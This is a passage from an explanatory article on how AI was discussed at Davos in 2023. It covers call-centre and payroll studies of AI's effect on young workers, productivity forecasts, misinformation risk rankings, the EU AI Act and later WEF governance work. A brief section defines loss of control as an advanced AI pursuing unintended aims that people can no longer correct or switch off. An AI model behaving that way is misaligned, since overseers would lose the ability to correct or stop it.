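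Fried asked where experienced radiologists would come from if machines took over most of the work. Brynjolfsson's reply about the number of radiologists and their 26 tasks did not really answer this, because a profession can grow for years while the work beginners learn from disappears. The shortage of experienced people becomes visible only later.

### The call-centre study

Brynjolfsson's best evidence for augmentation came from call centres. He described software from a company called Cresta that suggests replies while a person deals with the customer. He said this arrangement had done "dramatically better" and had "closed a lot of the wage and skill gap". Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) released the first draft of their study, *Generative AI at Work*, in April, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version in 2025. The paper does not name the software company,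 so the link to Cresta rests on his remarks in Davos.

The researchers had data on 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software firm. The assistant used a GPT model with extra training on past conversations, including information about which agents were top performers. Only the agents saw its suggestions, which they could ignore. The firm introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. Because training places and licences were limited, the 1,636 agents who received access got it at different times. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's performance after getting the tool with the change over the same months among colleagues who did not yet have it.

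These agents resolved about two chats an hour before they had the assistant and 0.3 more with it, a gain of 15 per cent. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, and the least skilled fifth gained 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth became no more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. When the software was down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

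Managers chose who got the tool first, so they might have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used the date each team started, the estimated gain was larger, which makes it less likely that the managers' choices explain the gain. The study is strong evidence about one firm, but it supports less than Brynjolfsson claimed on stage. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they could not show that a wage gap had closed. According to Global Geneva, Brynjolfsson also described a comparison of people, machines and the two together, but the study compared only agents with and without the assistant.

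The researchers could not observe the firm's overall demand for labour either. They wrote that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by looking for software to replace them altogether.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by a newer task count, based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each O*NET task was to language models, and divided the occupations into five groups.

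Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent from November 2022, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent. So far, this fits Brynjolfsson's prediction that machines would not replace whole occupations. But among employees aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, which makes Fried's question about future experts look well chosen. Sorrell's 25-year-old planner is also in the affected age group.

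Customer service is one of the exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, shows employment falling for the youngest representatives and growing for those over 30. Novices in the same kinds of jobs had gained the most from an AI assistant. The payroll data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Firms may need fewer beginners when beginners become competent in two months, or they may have moved from assistants to bots that answer customers themselves.

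Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models, and separated requests that handed over a task from those in which a person worked with the model. Employment of young people fell in jobs where handing over tasks was common. In jobs where people commonly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. This supports the panel's distinction between automation and augmentation. The prediction about wages has less support so far, since base pay has followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries.

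The 19 per cent compares groups of workers and doesn't measure how much of the difference AI caused. Some of the divergence began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. That may mean something else went wrong for young graduates, or that AI is best at what universities teach. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, the three economists wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause, though Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that whatever the cause is, it is not going away.

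In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data for the same period. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link with AI weakened considerably after accounting for remote work. Repeating that analysis on the payroll data did not remove the link. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, so the evidence for an effect on young office workers is much stronger than the evidence for any particular national figure.

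### Productivity

According to Savchuk, Brynjolfsson had bet $400 that American productivity growth outside farming would average more than 1.8 per cent a year through 2029, while the Congressional Budget Office expected less than 1.5 per cent. Shukla set a higher target in Davos. He said that with no population growth, the world had to double productivity in 20 years, which requires growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. At 1.8 per cent, doubling would take about 39 years.

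Even growth at these rates would not prove that AI was responsible. If the call centre's 15 per cent gain applied to a tenth of all hours worked, national productivity would see a one-time rise of about 1.5 per cent. Spread over five years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, and ordinary swings in demand or investment can easily hide or produce a change of that size.

### "Preventing Jobless Growth"

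Three years after the panel, on 21 January 2026, Brynjolfsson moderated a Davos session called "Preventing Jobless Growth". The World Economic Forum's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026) asked whether generative AI would lead to "shared prosperity or widening exclusion". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), Brynjolfsson explained that productivity is output divided by input, so it can rise because people produce more or because fewer people work. He cited a 13 per cent fall in employment for the youngest exposed workers, and about 16 per cent in newer data. A later calculation, which used a different method, showed the employment gap growing from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

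He asked Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the technology-services company Cognizant, why such capable systems had so little effect on the national figures. Kumar made the electricity argument with a shorter delay, saying that most technologies took eight to ten years to deliver their value and that companies had to reinvent their processes first. But he also said that Cognizant had hired more school graduates in the past year than ever before. The less productive half of its staff had gained 36 per cent from AI and the other half 17 per cent, a pattern much like the call centre's. Cognizant was using the technology to take on beginners, although it sells this kind of reinvention to other companies, and one employer's hiring can rise while its industry's falls.

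Jonas Prising, head of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, doubted that AI explained the trouble young people were having, because employers always prefer experienced staff when the labour market weakens. Brynjolfsson replied that employment had risen among young people in the jobs least exposed to AI, such as home health aides, but acknowledged that his evidence showed only a correlation.

He also asked the economist Laura D'Andrea Tyson whether this time was different. She saw no evidence that technology had ever caused long-term unemployment, but said that the creation of new jobs was "a 40-year process" and that the gains from the digital revolution had gone to capital. According to Digital Watch's summary, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, asked whether anyone could name a transition that had gone well. She cited the loss of manufacturing in the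 industrial Midwest as one that had not.

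## How misinformation and safety were raised

Worries about AI in Davos went beyond jobs. On 3 January, almost two weeks before the meeting, Eurasia Group, a New York consultancy that advises companies and investors on politics, had ranked generative AI third on its annual list of top risks.

### "Weapons of mass disruption"

Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) argued that anyone could now cheaply produce realistic text, images and video from a few sentences of instruction. The consultancy expected the volume of content to rise exponentially, until most citizens could no longer reliably tell fact from fiction. Social media platforms, which earn money by holding people's attention, would spread the fakes and erode trust. Politicians could use cheap bots that passed for humans to promote fringe candidates and conspiracy theories. Eurasia Group expected to see this in the early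 American primary campaign and in elections in Spain and Pakistan, and thought the Polish parliamentary election was Russia's most obvious target.

It also predicted that people would impersonate executives, invent product reviews in bulk and mislead automated share trading. A small example of the last came on 22 May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on Twitter and American share prices dipped for a few minutes.

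Eurasia Group sells advice on such risks, and it admitted that it would have written more about AI's productivity gains in a different kind of report. ChatGPT had supplied the title in under five seconds. When Ian Bremmer, the consultancy's founder, presented the list, he complained that "no one talks about the flip side" of these technologies until a crisis hits, according to GZERO Media, which he also founded.

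### The Forum's own ranking

The World Economic Forum's annual risk report, *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), came out on 11 January and gave AI much less weight. More than 1,200 experts from business, government, universities and civil society had answered its survey between 7 September and 5 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the survey closed.

The experts rated how severe 32 risks would be over the next two years and the next ten. The World Economic Forum had just added misinformation (false information) and disinformation (false information spread to deceive) to its list as a single risk. AI had no entry of its own and came under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which ranked last over two years.

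| Edition | Misinformation and disinformation, 2 years | Misinformation and disinformation, 10 years | Adverse outcomes of AI, 2 years | Adverse outcomes of AI, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16th | 11th | 32nd (all frontier technologies) | 18th (all frontier technologies) |
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

More than 1,400 people answered the survey for the 2024 edition in September 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024). The Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) linked the rise of misinformation to generative AI and to coming elections involving almost three billion people.

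The ranks are based on respondents' estimates of how bad each risk would be, not on counts of false stories, the people who believed them or the votes they changed. They are also relative, so misinformation can rise when people worry less about the cost of living. By September 2023, respondents had also had ten months of news about ChatGPT. The jump from 16th to 1st is good evidence that opinion moved quickly among the kind of people who go to Davos, but it does not show that the danger grew as quickly.

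AI itself has stayed near the bottom of the two-year risk ranking and near the top of the ten-year ranking. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to respondents either seeing AI's dangers as distant or counting them under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

### Caution from DeepMind, law from Brussels

On 17 January Axios held a reception in Davos on the "promises and perils" of AI. It was sponsored by DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, appeared in a sponsored segment. According to Axios, they stressed that developers had to understand AI's power and possible consequences, and use that understanding to build an ethical framework from the earliest stages. They described their own approach as "bold and responsible",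 in contrast to Silicon Valley's old motto, "move fast and break things".

Nadella made a similar point the next day about safety at the design stage. Both companies sell or develop AI and were describing their own intentions. Axios' summary gives no example of a system that DeepMind had delayed or changed out of caution. DeepMind also had a competitive reason to stress care that week, because its rival OpenAI had drawn wide attention by releasing an error-prone chatbot.

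Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, spoke at the same reception about the EU's AI Act, which was to be the first law specifically on AI. Axios described the act as still in its early stages, with policymakers trying to set limits without holding back European industry. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI systems by use, with stricter rules for areas such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT was hard to fit into that scheme because the same model can write a poem or assess a job applicant.

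Maydell was one of the few people discussing AI's risks in Davos who could help write binding rules. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Europe introduces first-ever AI rules* (2023). By then, its text required makers of generative systems to disclose that content was AI-generated. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

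### A refused Army contract

The Forum's official session on responsible AI, "Investing in AI, with Care", took place on 18 January. According to the World Economic Forum's *Investing in AI, with Care* (2023), early investors have great influence over which technologies "see the light of day", and the panel would discuss how they could use that influence to limit the risks. Hanzade Dogan of Hepsiburada warned of a dystopia on this panel. "It's that serious, what we are facing," she added, but in the quoted remarks she didn't say how the dystopia would come about.

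Tom Siebel, chief executive of the business-software company C3.ai, said his company had refused a big military contract to help determine Army promotions because the system would inevitably recommend white, male graduates of West Point, the Army's officer academy. He advised others not to take on such work either, according to Axios.

Such a system learns from past decisions. If promotion boards have favoured certain officers, the software gives higher scores to anyone with the characteristics those officers share. Deleting race and sex from the records does not solve the problem, because other details, such as the academy someone attended or their first posting, can stand in for them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

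C3.ai never built the promotions system, so Siebel's "inevitably" was an untested prediction. The story also made his company look principled in front of possible customers. But he described a decision that had cost his firm money, while most speakers who raised risks in Davos described only an attitude. His example had little to do with ChatGPT, since software that scores people from their records is an older form of AI.

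### Microsoft and the threat to democracy

The organisers of the GZERO Media event on 19 January asked whether 2023 was a "tipping point" for AI, as Eurasia Group had written in its list. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, moderated. His four guests included Bremmer, who had founded GZERO Media, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which was GZERO Media's partner for the event.

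According to GZERO Media, Bremmer said that AI could raise productivity but that its tools "can become weapons in the wrong hands", and that rogue actors were more powerful than ever. He also thought disinformation had replaced the digital divide, the gap between people with and without internet access, as a topic of conversation at Davos. Still, he called AI the best chance of fighting climate change.

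Azeem Azhar, the newsletter founder, asked Smith why Microsoft would invest more in OpenAI despite the threat to democracy. According to GZERO Media's *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, Smith replied that Microsoft had strict compliance rules to stop ChatGPT from doing harm, which it needed in order to build the technology into all its products. He also said generative AI could help people express themselves creatively and think critically.

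The part about compliance is relevant because a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts, but only for its own customers. Azhar pointed out at the same event how important open-source AI was, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without Microsoft's rules. Political text is also hard to police because a legitimate letter to a newspaper, written by one voter with a chatbot's help, may have the same wording as one of 10,000 deceptive letters from invented voters. Smith's point about creativity and critical thinking concerns a benefit of the technology, not its potential harm to elections.

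Azhar was more optimistic about competition with China. In GZERO Media's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence*, he argues that researchers explore less when they do not know which questions are forbidden and the penalty for asking them is high. This is plausible for political and social research, but these restrictions have not kept Chinese engineers from building strong models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American systems on many reasoning tests.

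Eileen Donahoe, then director of Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator and a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, thought society had done too little about disinformation through culture and civic education. She was undecided about banning AI. According to GZERO Media's *Artificial intelligence and the importance of civics*, she understood people such as her Stanford colleague Larry Diamond, who wanted to stop AI before it ruined democracy, but she also believed that OpenAI's founders were sincerely committed to humanity's future. Their sincerity is a weak safeguard because other people would be the ones using the technology for propaganda.

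### Disinformation at a price of zero

Brett Solomon, executive director of the digital-rights organisation Access Now, told Axios that human rights activists and journalists, already under attack, would now also have to defend themselves against AI-generated "phishing attacks, impersonations and falsehoods". Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many used to be recognisable by their bad spelling and generic greetings, but a language model can remove both, in almost any language.

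An attack like this has to fool only one person, so it can do serious damage without changing public opinion. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues.

At the closing-day panel on office jobs, Martin Sorrell asked Erik Brynjolfsson what worried him. Brynjolfsson cited the tools' ability to produce "information and disinformation at scale". Global Geneva reports that he argued that if disinformation costs nothing to produce, "the quantity tends to go to a very large number". He said society would need control mechanisms "very shortly".

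People make more of something when it costs less, but producing propaganda is only one part of influencing people, and readers have no more time than before. Suppose someone reads 100 posts a day and one of them is false. If propagandists produce ten times as many false posts and the feed selects posts at random, about nine of the 100 will be false (10 ÷ 109 ≈ 0.09). Real feeds favour accounts the reader follows and posts that other people have already liked, so most of the additional posts may reach almost nobody. A false post that does reach a reader affects an election only if the reader believes it and that belief affects their vote.

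Research since then supports the claim about quantity better than the fears about its effects. Countries with more than half the world's population held major elections in 2024, but *Generative Propaganda* (2025) cites a finding that people used AI less than researchers had expected to fake events involving candidates. Creators and people who work against propaganda described other uses, such as tailoring messages to narrow audiences and "AIPasta", in which software rewords the same message many times so that the copies look like the opinions of different people.

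Voice cloning was used both deceptively and openly in the elections that Eurasia Group had named. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote, but Biden won easily. In Pakistan, Imran Khan's party published speeches in a clone of his voice while he was in prison and labelled them as AI-generated.

Politicians have continued to adopt the technology. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that campaigns and their supporters had spent nearly $80 million to broadcast AI ads in the 2026 American election cycle. The paper's review of earlier research concludes that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people) are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters feel about a candidate. This conclusion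 fits Eurasia Group's warning about trust, but not the idea that fakes would easily win elections.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes AI-generated content suggesting that the British government was about to ban people from taking more than two flights a year. It argues that repeated exposure to such claims could change attitudes to climate policy. The concern is reasonable, but the example does not show that anybody changed their mind.

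AI can change political opinions under some conditions. In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for a candidate they opposed moved several points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. But the participants had agreed to the conversation and gave it their full attention, and people who see automated posts may not pay them that much attention. Brynjolfsson was probably right about the quantity of disinformation, but nobody has shown that this quantity decided a national election.

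### Loss of control

The published accounts of these events cover misinformation, bias, factual errors and deliberate misuse. Alex Karp also raised military use in remarks to Reuters, though he presented it as an advantage. The available record of the 2023 meeting contains no discussion of another possible danger, loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

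Donahoe came closest to discussing the danger of AI smarter than humans. GZERO Media reports that she was as worried about AI's actual effects on human rights as about the "menace" of bots becoming smart and perhaps someday smarter than humans. She is not reported to have said what a smarter machine might do. On the closing-day panel, Sorrell brought up artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but only in relation to employment. Brynjolfsson replied that it was "still a ways off" because existing systems matched or surpassed humans only at certain tasks.

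People may have discussed loss of control in private or in sessions that no reporter covered. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said after the 2024 meeting that fewer conversations that year had focused on superhuman or sentient AI running amok (Stanford HAI, 2024). This suggests that some people had raised the subject at an earlier meeting.

The subject's absence from the 2023 record is still believable, because it reached a wide public only that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Hassabis signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That warning was much more specific than any in the summary of the DeepMind segment in Davos.

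### Was 2023 the "gee whiz" year?

Chris Padilla, IBM's vice-president for government and regulatory affairs, thought the tone had changed by January 2024. "Last year, the conversation was 'gee whiz,'" he told the Washington Post. "Now, it's what are the risks?"

In 2023, most executives talked to reporters about using ChatGPT for emails, speeches and coding, and many of the warnings were general. A year later, the Swiss president, Viola Amherd, opened the meeting by calling for global governance of AI. Sam Altman said he was "nervous" about AI's effect on elections, and OpenAI announced election protections that week. Maydell, back in Davos, hoped that 2024 would not be the year in which people lost trust in democracy because of disinformation.

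But Padilla overstates the contrast. Eurasia Group had published its warning before the 2023 meeting began, the Forum had held a session on investing in AI carefully, and Azhar had publicly asked Microsoft's president about democracy. Later, the people raising the risks were more prominent and did so at more events. Padilla's account also suited his employer, IBM, which was advertising "trustworthy AI" on the streets of Davos in 2024 and would benefit if customers came to see safety as the main problem.

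### What the Forum set up afterwards

The World Economic Forum and the non-profit AI Commons held a summit on generative AI in San Francisco from 26 to 28 April 2023. More than 100 researchers, executives, officials and members of civil society took part. In the Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), Klaus Schwab said that the time to act was now, "before the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes".

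The World Economic Forum published the results in June as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), a list of 30 proposals. Several addressed problems speakers had raised in Davos. The list recommends that companies trace where AI-generated content comes from, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and have varied teams look for weaknesses in a model from its design onwards. The most demanding proposal was a review of AI products before and after release, modelled on clinical trials and run by an independent auditor or international agency, possibly with a licensing system.

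The recommendations were voluntary and included no deadlines or penalties. Employees of Microsoft, Google and Meta were among those who helped produce them. Their involvement gave the Forum access to expertise that few governments had, but it also meant companies were helping to write the standards for their own products.

On 15 June, the day after the European Parliament's vote, the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance to put such recommendations into practice. Its three areas of work were safe systems, sustainable uses, and regulation. The announcement by the World Economic Forum (2023) included endorsements from senior executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM. Smith, who had defended the OpenAI investment in January, wrote Microsoft's endorsement.

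In November the alliance brought more than 200 people to another summit in San Francisco. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023), participants called for a robust international framework and wider access to data and computing power. They did not settle whether companies should release powerful models openly, the issue that limited Smith's answer to Azhar. They asked for clearer definitions and a careful look at the benefits and drawbacks.

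The organisation has since grown to 603 members from more than 500 organisations, and the Forum now calls it the AI Global Alliance. The Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* states its purpose as driving the global adoption of AI that is transparent, accountable and in line with society's needs. The alliance published a report on evaluating and governing AI agents in November 2025, but its seven reports from the first half of 2026 are mainly about adoption, business transformation and national competitiveness.
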